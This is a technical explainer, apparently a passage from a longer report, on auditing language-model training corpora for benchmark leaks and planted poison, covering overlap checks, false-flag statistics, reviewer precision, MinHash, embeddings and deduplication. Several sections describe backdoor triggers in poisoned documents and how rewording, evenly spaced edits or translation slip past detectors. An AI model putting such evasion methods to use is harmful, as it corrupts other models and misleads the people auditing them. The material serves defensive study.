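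It is also hard to find 12 million documents that are certainly clean. A random sample of that size from the running example's corpus would contain three planted records on average, and counting those as false flags would make the check look worse than it is. The auditor can avoid this by reading every flagged document in the sample, or by using a crawl from before the suspected attack. However, that crawl may contain a different mix of pages, with a different rate of accidental matches.

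### False flags in real scans

Three scans with decon give an idea of the rates in practice. In the *FLUX* scan, decon flagged 3.9 documents per million. The developers automatically removed every document above the threshold, so the count doesn't show how many were leaks and how many were coincidental matches, but the rate of false flags was at most 3.9 per million documents.

*QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes a collection of 159.6 million machine-written documents about science and technology. Its developers confirmed 17 contaminated documents. They also inspected 190 matches with SQuAD and found all of them false. If each match was in a different document, that is about 1.2 false flags per million documents. If there were also no other flags, the precision before inspection was 17 ÷ 207, or 8%.

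Every flag in the third scan was false. For *MidTool*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a training dataset of 11.2 million samples to teach language models to use software tools. They checked it against three tool-use benchmarks with decon's default settings, except for a lower minimum length so that short benchmark items would count. The scan flagged fewer than 20 candidates, all web pages that matched one benchmark, BFCLv3, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly. The researchers read these pages and found ordinary documentation that shared phrases with the benchmark but contained none of its questions or answers.

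Since the dataset has 6.86 million web samples, the false-flag rate on web text was under 3 per million. This is in line with the other two scans. At one to three false flags per million, the running example would have between 1,000 and 3,000 of them, and precision would be between 8% and 20% if the check found all 250 planted documents. (These rates come from searches for benchmark questions, so the rate for a particular known poison could be much higher or lower.)

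If a dataset contains no leaked items, every flag will be false, however good the check is, so a precision of zero in the *MidTool* audit does not mean that decon worked badly. The result also does not prove that the dataset is clean, because the audit didn't measure what share of leaked documents decon would detect. If decon had a 50% chance of detecting each leaked document, independently of the others, finding none would make it unlikely that there were five or more.

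The scan covered the web pages, the PDFs and the samples written by language models, but not the raw code. For the code, Jiang and colleagues excluded a list of benchmark repositories during collection, which would not keep out a copy in an unlisted repository. They point out that matching n-grams can't rule out similarity of meaning or structure, which matters for tool definitions because two of them can describe the same function in different words. The reference text consisted of benchmark items, so the audit provides no evidence about poisoned documents.

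### Many documents and many reference texts

An auditor usually searches for many reference texts at once, and each of them is another opportunity for a clean document to match by accident. Suppose that a clean document has a probability r of matching any one reference text, and that the auditor searches for R of them. If the matches are independent, the false-positive rate for the document is

a = 1 − (1 − r)^R ≈ R × r.

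If r is one in a billion and the benchmark has 1,000 questions, a is one in a million, and the running example has 1,000 false flags. With the 303,139 benchmark items in Kim and colleagues' index, the same r would produce about 303,000. In practice the increase is smaller, because many items share instructions or stock phrases and match the same documents. Kim and colleagues also repeated their scan under several other matching rules, which is a good way to check whether a result depends on the rule. But an auditor who flagged every document that matched under any of the rules would get the false flags from all of them.

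An auditor usually starts by giving each document a p-value, the probability that a clean document would score at least as high. If the auditor flags every document with a p-value below 5%, a billion clean documents will produce about 50 million false flags. Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This limits the chance of even one false flag to 5%, but it also makes planted records harder to find.

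Many auditors would accept a few false flags as long as most flags were true. For that purpose, it is better to control the false discovery rate, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the expected proportion of false rejections. For an overlap check, this is the share of flags that are expected to be false. The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which dates from 1995:

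1. Sort the m documents by p-value, from the smallest to the largest.
2. Compare the p-value at each rank k with k × q ÷ m, where q is the false discovery rate that the auditor will tolerate.
3. Find the last rank at which the p-value is no larger than this limit, and flag every document up to and including that rank.

The p-value threshold rises with the number of documents that meet it. With 1,000 documents and a q of 5%, a single flag requires a p-value of 0.00005 or less, but if ten documents have p-values of 0.0005 or less, the auditor can flag all ten. If nothing is planted, any flag is a false discovery, so controlling the rate at 5% means the auditor should flag something in at most one such audit out of 20.

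### The limit set by calibration

The difficulty is in getting p-values small enough. Nobody knows exactly how the overlap scores of clean documents are distributed, so an auditor has to estimate the p-value from a calibration set, a collection of n documents known to be clean:

p-value = (1 + the number of calibration documents that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + n).

With n calibration documents, the lowest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (1 + n), which a document gets when it scores higher than all of them. The size of the calibration set therefore limits how strong the evidence can be.

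Banaei and colleagues compared each candidate with 3,865 documents that they had held out of training, so their smallest possible p-value was 1 ÷ 3,866, or 0.00026. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with q at 5%. For the procedure to flag anything, the number of candidates that score above the entire calibration set has to be at least

k = m ÷ (q × (1 + n)).

When the model had trained on half of the candidates, a pool held about 1,930 candidates, and at least ten of them had to pass this bar. With the main measure, the procedure identified no training documents at any prevalence from 0.2% to 50%. With a refined measure that allowed for how much the scores vary within each document, it identified 54 of the 4,832 training documents at a prevalence of 50%, along with three documents that the model had not seen. It identified about two training documents at 20% and almost none at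 5% or below. The procedure found so few partly because a single exposure leaves only a faint trace in a model, so a larger calibration set would not have solved the problem by itself.

For a web corpus, however, the calibration limit alone would keep the procedure from flagging the planted documents. With a billion candidates and 3,865 calibration documents, about 5.2 million candidates would have to score above the whole calibration set before the procedure flagged any of them. The 250 planted documents would be too few on their own, even if each were an exact copy of the reference text. For 250 documents to be enough at a q of 5%, the calibration set would need about 80 million clean documents.

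The p-values are also not independent, because they are all computed from the same calibration set, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains. An unrepresentative set therefore shifts all of them together. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (2021) analyses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with such p-values. If the calibration set grows while the number of tests stays the same, the auditor comes closer to knowing the clean distribution exactly. A web audit is in the opposite situation, with far more tests than calibration documents.

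The procedure can still control the false discovery rate on average across the calibration sets an auditor might draw, but the rate may be too high for a particular set. In simulations from *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), ordinary p-values controlled the rate for a given calibration set only when the set was very large. Adjusted p-values, which are more conservative, controlled it for at least 90% of the sets.

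The formula for chance matches ignores quotations and boilerplate, so its p-values would be far too small and it can't replace the calibration set. Reading the flagged documents is more reliable, because a person who sees a complete benchmark question and its answer on a page can recognise the leak without a p-value.

### Can an excess of flags reveal contamination?

If there are too many flags to read, an auditor might still be able to tell from their number that something is wrong. Suppose that a clean corpus would produce B false flags on average. If each one occurs independently, the count varies from corpus to corpus with a standard deviation of about √B. An auditor who reports contamination only when the count exceeds B + 1.64√B will raise a false alarm 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of exceeding that limit, the planted records have to raise the expected count by a further 0.84√B.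 The number of extra flags needed is therefore

1.64√B + 0.84√B ≈ 2.5√B.

The table shows what this means for the running example, with perfect sensitivity.

| False-positive rate | Expected false flags (B) | Extra flags needed for 80% power | Power against 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 79 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 249 | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 786 | 20% |
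| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,487 | 8% |

With 10,000 false flags, 250 planted documents are just detectable, although only about one flag in 40 is true. With 100,000 false flags, the same documents can't be distinguished from normal variation in the number of flags. Missed records also weaken the test. At 80% sensitivity, only 200 of the planted documents would be flagged, and with 10,000 false flags the test's power would fall from 80% to about 64%.

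The table also assumes that the auditor knows B exactly. If B is 10,000, an error of 2.5% is 250 flags, which is enough to hide all the planted records or to make it look as if there are 250 when there are none. If the auditor estimates B from a clean collection as large as the corpus itself, chance variation in that collection raises the number of extra flags needed from 249 to about 350. If the clean collection has only 10 million documents, it will produce about 100 false flags, give or take 10. Scaling that estimate up to a billion documents gives an uncertainty of 1,000 flags, and the audit would need about 2,500 extra flags.

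False flags also tend to come in groups, because a single quotation can appear on many pages. If each accidental match affects ten documents, the standard deviation of the count is √10 times as large, and the number of extra flags needed when B is 10,000 rises to about 790.

Banaei and colleagues' experiment shows that a group test's reliability depends on its baseline. They could seldom identify individual documents, but when they paired each document with a similar one that the model had not seen, they needed only 13 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the group. (The average difference within a pair was 0.71 standard deviations, and (2.5 ÷ 0.71)² is a little over 12.) When they instead compared 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted into the training data with posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer website, the test gave a false positive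 in more than 99.9% of trials. The model had trained on other papers, which had made all text of that type more predictable to it.

Testing more documents would not have corrected this error, because the two groups really were different. Similarly, a corpus that contains more exam papers or software documentation than the clean collection will produce more accidental matches, which the auditor could mistake for contamination. An excess of flags is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it is weak evidence of contamination unless the clean collection closely resembles the corpus.

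Counting flags by shard can make the test much more powerful. Suppose again that the corpus is stored in 1,000 shards, and that a clean shard would have ten false flags on average. Even after a Bonferroni correction for testing all 1,000 shards, a shard with 25 flags stands out. If all 250 planted documents were in one shard, it would have about 260 flags. Even with 100,000 false flags in the whole corpus, that shard would have about 350 flags where 100 were expected. This doesn't help if the planted documents are spread evenly over the shards.

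Flags can also be concentrated in a few datasets without contamination. In *K2-Horizon*, about two thirds of the documents the developers removed came from four datasets. This could reflect leaks, or those datasets could be large or contain a lot of text that resembles exam questions. The auditor has to compare the rate in each dataset with the rate expected for that type of text.

### What a review adds

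A review of the flagged documents can raise precision far more cheaply than making the overlap check itself nearly perfect. The overlap check reads everything quickly, and a person or a large language model then examines only the flags. If the overlap check has sensitivity s₁ and false-positive rate a₁, and the review accepts a fraction s₂ of the true flags and a₂ of the false ones, the final precision is

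s₁s₂p ÷ (s₁s₂p + a₁a₂(1 − p)).

Suppose the overlap check finds all 250 planted documents, and the reviewer spends one minute per document, accepting 90% of true flags and 1% of false ones. The results for the running example are as follows.

| False-positive rate of the overlap check | Documents to review | Reading time | False flags left | Final precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,250 | 1,671 hours | 1,000 | 18% |
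| 1 in 100,000 | 10,250 | 171 hours | 100 | 69% |
| 1 in a million | 1,250 | 21 hours | 10 | 96% |

In every row, the review keeps 225 of the planted documents flagged and wrongly clears 25. Whether the reading is practical depends almost entirely on the overlap check's false-flag rate. One person could finish in about three working days at one false flag per million documents, but the job would take most of a working year at 1 in 10,000, and more than four fifths of the flags left after review would be false.

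*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, describes how the developers compared training samples with 30 benchmarks. They removed text templates that recur across a dataset, then shortlisted similar pairs using shared n-grams and similarity of meaning. A language model then rated each pair, and the developers removed samples whose contamination it rated as severe. Only about 3% of the pairs received that rating, so removing everything on the shortlist would have discarded mostly samples rated as harmless or only mildly contaminated. The developers removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data.

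The test set combined more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks with a similar number of unrelated questions from the same subjects. The judge recognised 87.5% of the altered questions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, and wrongly accepted only one unrelated question. An a₂ of about 1 in 10,000 would be a hundredth of the rate in the table. But a judge may do worse on real flags, because the clean documents that get flagged are the ones that most resemble the benchmark.

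Human labels give a better idea of how much a review improves precision. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) compared about 1.67 million mathematics training problems with 1,949 benchmark problems. An automatic search reduced the 3.3 billion possible pairs to 21,796 candidates. Two people labelled a sample of 594 candidates without seeing any scores. They agreed on 89.4%, and a further reading settled the rest.

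Xin split the sample into two parts that shared no datasets or benchmark questions. A rule based mainly on n-grams was correct for 18% of the pairs it flagged in one part and 70% in the other. A policy that also used a language model's verdicts was correct for 95% and 98%, excluding pairs that the human reviewers could not decide. If all the undecided pairs were false positives, those figures would fall to 81% and 94%.

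The precision formula explains why the same n-gram rule was much more precise in one part of the sample than in the other. Xin's figures imply that real contamination made up about 4% of the candidates in the first part and 11% in the second. The rule's false-positive rate was 5.6% in the first and 1.7% in the second, while its sensitivity was similar, at 26% and 30%. With these numbers, the formula gives precisions of about 18% and 70%, as Xin found. A developer who measured the rule's precision only on the second part would have greatly overestimated it for the first.

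### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

The formula for the two stages assumes that their errors are independent. This assumption is unlikely to hold if the reviewer relies on the same evidence as the overlap check. In Xin's datasets, many problems reuse a scenario with different numbers, so they share much of their wording with a benchmark problem but have a different answer. A reviewer who compares only the general appearance of the two texts could easily accept them as copies.

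Suppose that a false-flag rate of one in a million produces 1,000 false flags, that 200 of them are problems of this kind, and that the reviewer accepts all 200. If the reviewer also accepts 1% of the other 800, 208 false flags remain beside 225 true ones, and precision is 52% instead of 96%. A second reviewer with the same habits would add 21 hours of reading and still leave about 200 false flags. It would be more useful to ask the reviewer to solve both problems, or to check whether the page was online before the benchmark was published.

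Reviewers can agree and still be wrong if they share a misconception. Xin acknowledges this and notes that the same two people labelled all the pairs.

Review can't recover a planted record that the overlap check missed, because the reviewer sees only flagged records. Xin's policy found 98% of the contaminated pairs in the less familiar part of the sample, but this counts only pairs that the automatic search had proposed. If that search had used only n-grams, a reworded copy might never have reached the reviewer.

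## What happens when the planted text has been reworded?

Rewording breaks up the runs of words that an overlap check detects, but it often leaves the meaning intact. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how test items come to be reworded. A publisher may paraphrase a benchmark to raise a model's score without getting caught. Rewording can also be accidental, as when people rephrase questions in online discussions or developers train on another model's text that closely resembles a benchmark.

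### How many n-grams survive editing

Suppose that an editor changes each word of a passage independently with probability e. An n-gram survives only if all n of its words do, which has probability (1 − e)^n. A passage of W words contains W − n + 1 n-grams, so the expected number of survivors is

(W − n + 1) × (1 − e)^n.

The table applies this to a 100-word passage with 30% of its words changed. The last column gives the number of chance matches the original passage would produce in the running example, using the earlier formula with h = 6 and about 750 billion words of text.

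| n, in words | n-grams in the passage | Chance that each survives | Expected survivors | Chance that at least one survives | Chance matches in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 88 | 1.0% | 0.9 | 24% | Practically none |
| 8 | 93 | 5.8% | 5.4 | 86% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 96 | 17% | 16 | Over 99% | 67,000 |

Only 24% of reworded copies keep at least one 13-gram, although the average is 0.9 per copy. Surviving 13-grams come in groups, because a run of 16 unchanged words contains four of them.

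If an attacker reworded the passage separately for each of the 250 planted documents, a full scan that flags any shared 13-gram would find about 60 of them. With 8-grams it would find about 215. If the attacker reworded the passage once and posted that version 250 times, the scan would find all the copies or none, and the chance of finding them with 13-grams would be 24%.

Shortening n from 13 to 8 words is therefore a good choice when the auditor is searching for one known passage. It works less well with a large reference text because more n-grams match by chance. With a benchmark of a million n-grams, 8-word matching would produce about 2,700 chance matches, in addition to matches from quotations and boilerplate. At five words, even a single passage produces far too many chance matches.

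Rules that require a large share of the reference text to match fail after much less editing. For 80% of the n-grams to survive on average, the editor can change no more than 4.4% of the words if n is 5, or 1.7% if n is 13. Such a rule would usually miss a 100-word passage with ten random substitutions.

### Where the edits fall

The formula assumes that edits fall at random, but their positions can matter more than their number. If an editor rewrites the last 30 words of a 100-word passage, the first 70 still contain 58 of the original 13-grams. If the 30 changes are evenly spaced, no unchanged stretch is longer than three words, so no 5-gram survives.

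Edits made by hand tend to cluster. A student may rewrite the opening of an exam question and paste the rest. Names, numbers and technical terms have few substitutes, so they usually stay, and changing one word often forces a change in its neighbours. For copies like these, the formula underestimates how many n-grams survive. An attacker who knows the match length can instead space the edits evenly. Changing every 13th word alters only seven words in 100 and leaves no 13-gram intact, whereas random changes at the same rate would leave about 34 of the 88 intact.

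Language models can also spread their changes through the text. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a machine paraphrase of a GSM8K problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs. The paraphrase keeps 24 of the problem's 38 different words (63%) but none of its 48 5-grams. Keeping 63% of the words at random would have left about five 5-grams intact. The longest shared runs are four words long, "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market". The model also reordered some words, which breaks n-grams even when every word is kept.

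### Near-duplicate search with MinHash

Instead of looking for one long match, an auditor can look for documents that share many short ones. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct n-grams that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either:

J = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|.

The original duck problem has 48 distinct word 3-grams and the paraphrase has 52. They share five, so J is 5 ÷ 95, or 0.05.

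Calculating J for every pair of documents in a large corpus would take too long. MinHash estimates it from a short summary of each document. It hashes every n-gram in a document and keeps only the smallest hash. For any two documents, each n-gram in their combined set is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The documents' smallest hashes match only if both documents contain that n-gram, which has probability J. MinHash repeats this with, for example, 100 hash functions, and the share of the 100 smallest hashes that match estimates J with a standard error of at most 0.05.

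To avoid comparing the summaries pair by pair, the program divides each one into b bands of r values and sorts the documents by the contents of each band. It compares two documents only if they agree on a whole band. They agree on a given band with probability J^r and disagree on all b bands with probability (1 − J^r)^b, so the probability that the search proposes the pair is

1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

With 20 bands of five values, the results are as follows.

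| Jaccard similarity | Chance that the search proposes the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 4.7% |
| 0.4 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% |

This steep curve is useful for removing near-copies, because the search flags almost all pairs with a similarity of 0.8 and few with 0.3. Reworded text usually has a low similarity to the original, so the search is likely to miss it. If a share s of the n-grams survives and the edited text is equally long, the similarity is J = s ÷ (2 − s). For the passage with 30% of its words changed, s is 0.17 with 5-grams and J is only 0.09, so the search has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of flagging the pair. The chance reaches 50% only if the editor changed no more than about 8% of the words.

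The auditor can make the search more lenient. With 50 bands of two values, the search would propose the same pair 34% of the time, but it would also propose 0.5% of pairs with a similarity of 0.01. If a billion clean documents were that similar to the reference text, it would propose five million of them.

MinHash also works poorly for short planted comments, because J falls as the page around the comment gets longer. For an exact copy of a 37-word comment in a 1,000-word page, J with 5-grams is at most 33 ÷ 996, or 0.033. The auditor would have to compare the comment with short passages instead of whole pages, or use containment, the share of the comment's n-grams that appear in the page.

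### Reworded and translated test items

Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that reworded test items can evade an n-gram check and still raise a model's score. They had a language model rewrite each item, and try again if a detection method detected the result. They then tested several methods on questions from three MMLU subjects, with 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs. A 10-gram check had an F1 of at least 0.816 on verbatim copies but 0 on both English paraphrases and Chinese translations. The zero for English is partly due to the retries, which replaced versions that a check had caught. It shows that a determined person can evade the check, but not how often ordinary paraphrases do.

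Training on the paraphrases raised a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's GSM8K score from 28.7% to 95.3%, close to the 100% it reached after training on the real test. However, Yang and colleagues trained on the whole benchmark, which is far more text than an accidental leak would provide.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied contamination that was already in a training corpus. They searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later instruction data for semantic duplicates, which they define as training examples that would teach a model to solve a test item, however the examples are worded. A language model judged the candidate pairs. Every test item in MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, had at least one duplicate, as did about 76% of the items from CodeForces, a programming contest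 site. The researchers then applied published decontamination methods to the confirmed pairs.

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| MinHash with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

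These percentages understate how well the methods would detect reworded copies. Many programmers who have never seen MBPP have written a function to flatten a nested list, and the definition counts their code as a duplicate. Olmo 3's developers had also already removed some of the verbatim matches. The table still shows that n-gram checks find very little of the material that could teach a model the answers.

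Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether such material affects scores when it appears at a realistic rate. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. To match that rate for MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries, they wrote four new versions of each of 125 mysteries and mixed the 500 versions into 9,500 clean examples. Compared with training on clean examples alone, this raised the scores of three models by 13 to 17 percentage points on those mysteries and by 10 to 11 points on 125 others from the same benchmark. For Olmo 3, part of the gain on the other mysteries came from a fall in the score of the model trained only on clean examples. The training examples never included the original stories, so searching for their wording would have revealed little or nothing.

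Translation removes even more of the overlap, since an English question and its Arabic version may share only a few numbers. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small models on English training questions, with and without Arabic translations of the MMLU test. With all the translations included, scores on the English test rose by 2.8 to 11.3 points. One model began at 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may come from learning the answer format. On XQuAD, which supplies a passage containing the answer, two models improved and one model's score fell sharply.

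Auditors can avoid some of these losses by checking the text before translation. Idahl and colleagues filtered only the English documents for their training comparison and released their translated corpus without decontamination. If all 34,969 documents they flagged were translated into all 36 languages, the corpus could contain about 1.26 million translated versions that an English search would miss. When a corpus includes both the original and translated languages, the auditor has to check both. The training set in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) included the English originals of its questions, so the researchers also ran their 13-gram check against English test sets.

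### When rewriting removes the poison

The effect of rewording varies by type of poisoned document, because some poisons depend on exact strings. Graf and colleagues measured this in the rewriting experiment mentioned earlier. They took 257 to 310 poisoned documents of each type that had passed the quality filters, split them into paragraphs of up to 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

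| Type of poison | What had to survive | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | The trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated question | The verbatim repetition | 1.0% |
| Trigger in a harmful request with an unsafe answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same request and answer | The unsafe content | 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

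A document that loses its trigger can't teach the backdoor, even if the rest of its text survives. If 250 documents with an unsafe answer went through this rewriting, only about 17 would keep their trigger. To end up with 250 that kept it, an attacker would have to get about 3,700 into the corpus. If the documents contained random characters instead, similar to the poison in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the attacker would need about 21,000. When an overlap check misses a reworded document, the miss is usually harmless, because the rewriting has probably removed the trigger too. An auditor who knows the trigger can also search for it directly, since any document that still teaches the backdoor must contain it. This works best when the trigger is rare in ordinary text.

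The protection disappears if the developer trains on the original pages as well as the rewritten ones. The figures also come from one rewriting model and one set of instructions. Graf and colleagues tried other triggers, which survived no more often, but a trigger made of ordinary words might survive more often.

Claims are the harder problem because they can work without their original wording. Graf and colleagues also trained models on claims that favoured one company over its rival, then tested them on differently worded claims about the same companies. A clean 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's choice 52.5% of the time. This rose to 63.7% when the planted claims made up 0.001% of the training tokens.

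That result is not evidence that 250 comments would be enough. The model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of average length. The effect also shrank from 11.2 points to 2.3 after fine-tuning on clean conversations.

A laboratory that rewrites its own data can run the overlap check on the original pages first, so it can still find copies of any poison it already knows. It can't do this for text that somebody reworded before posting. Graf and colleagues point out that attackers can use language models to produce many different versions of the same message, and a search for shared wording may then find few of them.

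### Searching by meaning

The obvious remedy is to compare meanings instead of words. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The standard comparison between two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. An auditor can flag every document whose similarity to a reference text exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8.

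Xin tested this on the human-labelled sample described earlier, choosing the threshold on 448 pairs (the calibration set) and testing it on the other 146 (the held-out set). Before anyone labelled a pair, Xin fixed five possible thresholds and decided to use the lowest one with a conservative precision of at least 90% on the calibration set. Conservative precision treats every pair the reviewers were undecided about as a false positive.

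| Cosine threshold | Conservative precision, calibration set | Conservative precision, held-out set | Known contaminated pairs found, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5.0% | 15.8% | 99% |
| 0.85 | 10.5% | 27.8% | 97% |
| 0.90 | 21.2% | 65.0% | 88% |
| 0.95 | 20.8% | 78.3% | 63% |
| 0.98 | 20.8% | 65.6% | 30% |

No threshold came close to 90% on the calibration set, so Xin didn't select one. The 99% sensitivity at the lowest threshold is less impressive than it looks, because the embedding search proposed only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.80. Reworded copies below that level could enter the sample only if they shared enough n-grams.

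The low precision is partly due to the n-gram rule. Each of these rules also accepted any pair that the n-gram rule flagged, and most of those flags were wrong in the calibration set. At a threshold of 0.98, all of the false positives in that set came from the n-gram rule. Subtracting its flags from Xin's weighted counts leaves the pairs that only the embeddings found. At a threshold of 0.95, about a third of those pairs were real contamination in the calibration set, compared with about 97% in the held-out set. The samples are small, but a gap that wide suggests a threshold chosen on one group of datasets may perform very differently on another.

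Xin also checked how often removing a training problem would be a mistake. A training problem can resemble several benchmark problems, so even if one match is false, another may justify removing it. The reviewers therefore examined every proposed match for 80 training problems. The 0.80 threshold would have removed 59 of them, and 52 of those removals (88%) would have been mistakes. Five would have been correct, and the reviewers could not settle the other two. A threshold of 0.95 would have removed only five problems, one of them wrongly.

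Problems that reuse a scenario with different numbers cause most of the trouble, because an embedding gives little weight to a changed number. In an example Yang and colleagues give from GSM8K, a training problem and a test problem both ask for the combined ages of two people. Xin treats such a pair as a false match, while Yang and colleagues leave open whether it counts as contamination.

The 88% figure is an error rate for Xin's sample and embedding model, not for embeddings in general. Xin sampled five problems from most datasets, regardless of size, and chose only from problems that already had a proposed match. All the text was English-language mathematics, which reuses templates heavily, and the results come from one fairly small embedding model. Spiesberger and colleagues got a much better result on programming tasks: 60% to 85% of the sampled pairs scoring above 0.8 were duplicates.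 They used a larger embedding model and a broader definition of a duplicate, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Embedding similarity can also produce many false matches in a narrow field. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) compared a general instruction dataset with CyberMetric, a benchmark of 500 cybersecurity questions. Embedding similarity flagged 28% of the questions (about 140), a language model confirmed 0.6% (three), and an n-gram check found none. The researchers suggest that the embedding model was trained on little security text and so matched passages that shared vocabulary but not content. They used the language model on only a subset of the matches, so the confirmed figure may be too low.

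The best results come from using embeddings to make a shortlist and a language model to judge each pair, as in the policy from Xin's study described earlier. Computing time is a bigger obstacle than it is for n-grams. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 graphics processors to embed 260 gigabytes of text. At four bytes per token, the running example's trillion tokens would take about a month to embed on the same equipment, while a decon scan would take less than half a day.

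Searching by meaning works better for leaked test items than for planted opinions. If a reviewer finds that a question in the training data has the same content as a test question, that is enough to justify removing it. But if an attacker's comments praise one car brand over its rival, a search by meaning will also find sincere comments from people who prefer that brand. A shared opinion doesn't suggest a common source the way a long run of identical, distinctive words does. To tell the planted comments from the sincere ones, the auditor would need other evidence, such as the accounts that posted them or the dates they appeared.

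## Can overlap find planted text that nobody has a copy of?

An auditor with no reference text can still search the corpus for long strings that occur more than once, which an attacker leaves behind by posting the same text many times. The auditor can also compare the corpus with a collection believed to be clean, which can reveal short strings, such as a trigger, that occur more often than expected.

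### Long strings that repeat

Developers already search for repeated text to delete it. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, joined all the documents in a dataset into one long text and built a suffix array for it. The array puts all the occurrences of a string next to each other, so a program can find every repeat in one pass by comparing the start of each suffix with the start of the next. In the "banana" example, the neighbours "ana!" and "anana!" share their first three letters, so "ana" is a repeated string. Lee and colleagues counted only strings of at least 50 tokens, and when two documents shared such a string, they deleted it from one of the documents. They also used MinHash to find whole documents that were nearly identical.

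This method has almost nothing to match in poison like that of Souly and colleagues, whose documents share only a short tag. The copied openings could match their sources if those are also in the corpus. Their lengths are spread evenly up to 1,000 characters, and a match needs 50 tokens. *The Pile* (2021) gives a rate for web text that works out at about 4.4 characters per token, so 50 tokens take up about 218 characters. About 78% of the openings, or 195 of the 250, would be long enough to match. Deduplication might then delete the opening, but the tag and the gibberish would remain.

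If the attacker posted 250 verbatim copies, the search would find them, but they would look like ordinary duplicates. Lee and colleagues searched C4, a dataset of 360 million web documents, and found that repeated strings of 50 tokens or more made up 7.18% of its tokens, even though its developers had already removed many duplicates. MinHash found 1.8 million pairs of near-identical documents and 280 clusters of more than 5,000 documents, the largest containing 250,933. One 61-word sentence, which appears to be filler from pages about wedding design, occurred 61,036 times. At C4's rate, the running example would contain about 72 billion tokens of repeated text, and 250 copies of a 1,000-token document would contribute only 250,000 of them.

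Deduplication is more useful as a defence than as a detector, because it can remove planted copies without anyone recognising them as poison. Removing repeated strings would reduce 250 copies of a passage to one, even if the rest of each page was different. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, even 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor.

However, the passage has to be long enough. Lee and colleagues also searched a dataset of single news sentences, where 90% of the documents had fewer than 50 tokens and so could not match. Many of the comments that Graf and colleagues inserted into web pages would also be too short, since they averaged about 50 tokens.

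Some poison already on the web contains little repeated text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers, including a service that answers each request with newly generated text and code containing deliberate errors. They collected 2,000 responses from the service, and 98.0% were unique. In a sample checked by hand, 66.5% of the code documents had errors such as invented or misused functions. Yet a reproduction of the filters behind StarCoder2, a language model for code, accepted 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Common Crawl already held 564 distinct documents from three web addresses that served the output of such tools. That is more than twice the 250 in the running example, but the number alone is not evidence that the documents would harm a model.

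Self-comparison is also harder on a sample, because a single copy has nothing to match. The sample must include at least two copies. If 250 were planted, a 95% chance of including two requires reading 1.9% of the corpus, compared with 1.2% for including one. A match between two copies is still weak evidence. A 1% sample would contain two or three of the 250 copies on average, so the planted cluster would look like an accidental pair. To have a 95% chance of including at least ten copies, the auditor would need to read about 6% of the corpus.

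### Counting short strings

Lowering the minimum length to a few words or tokens would allow the check to find triggers, but nearly every string that short repeats somewhere. The auditor would then have to determine whether a string occurs more often than expected, which requires an actual and an expected count for each string.

Keeping an exact count of every string takes a lot of memory. *The Pile* reports 40.2 billion different 13-grams in its Common Crawl text alone. A common solution is a count-min sketch, a grid of counters with d rows and w columns. For each string it reads, the program adds one to a single counter in every row, chosen by that row's own hash function. Different strings sometimes share a counter, so a counter may be higher than a string's true count but never lower. The program takes the lowest of the string's d counters as its estimate.

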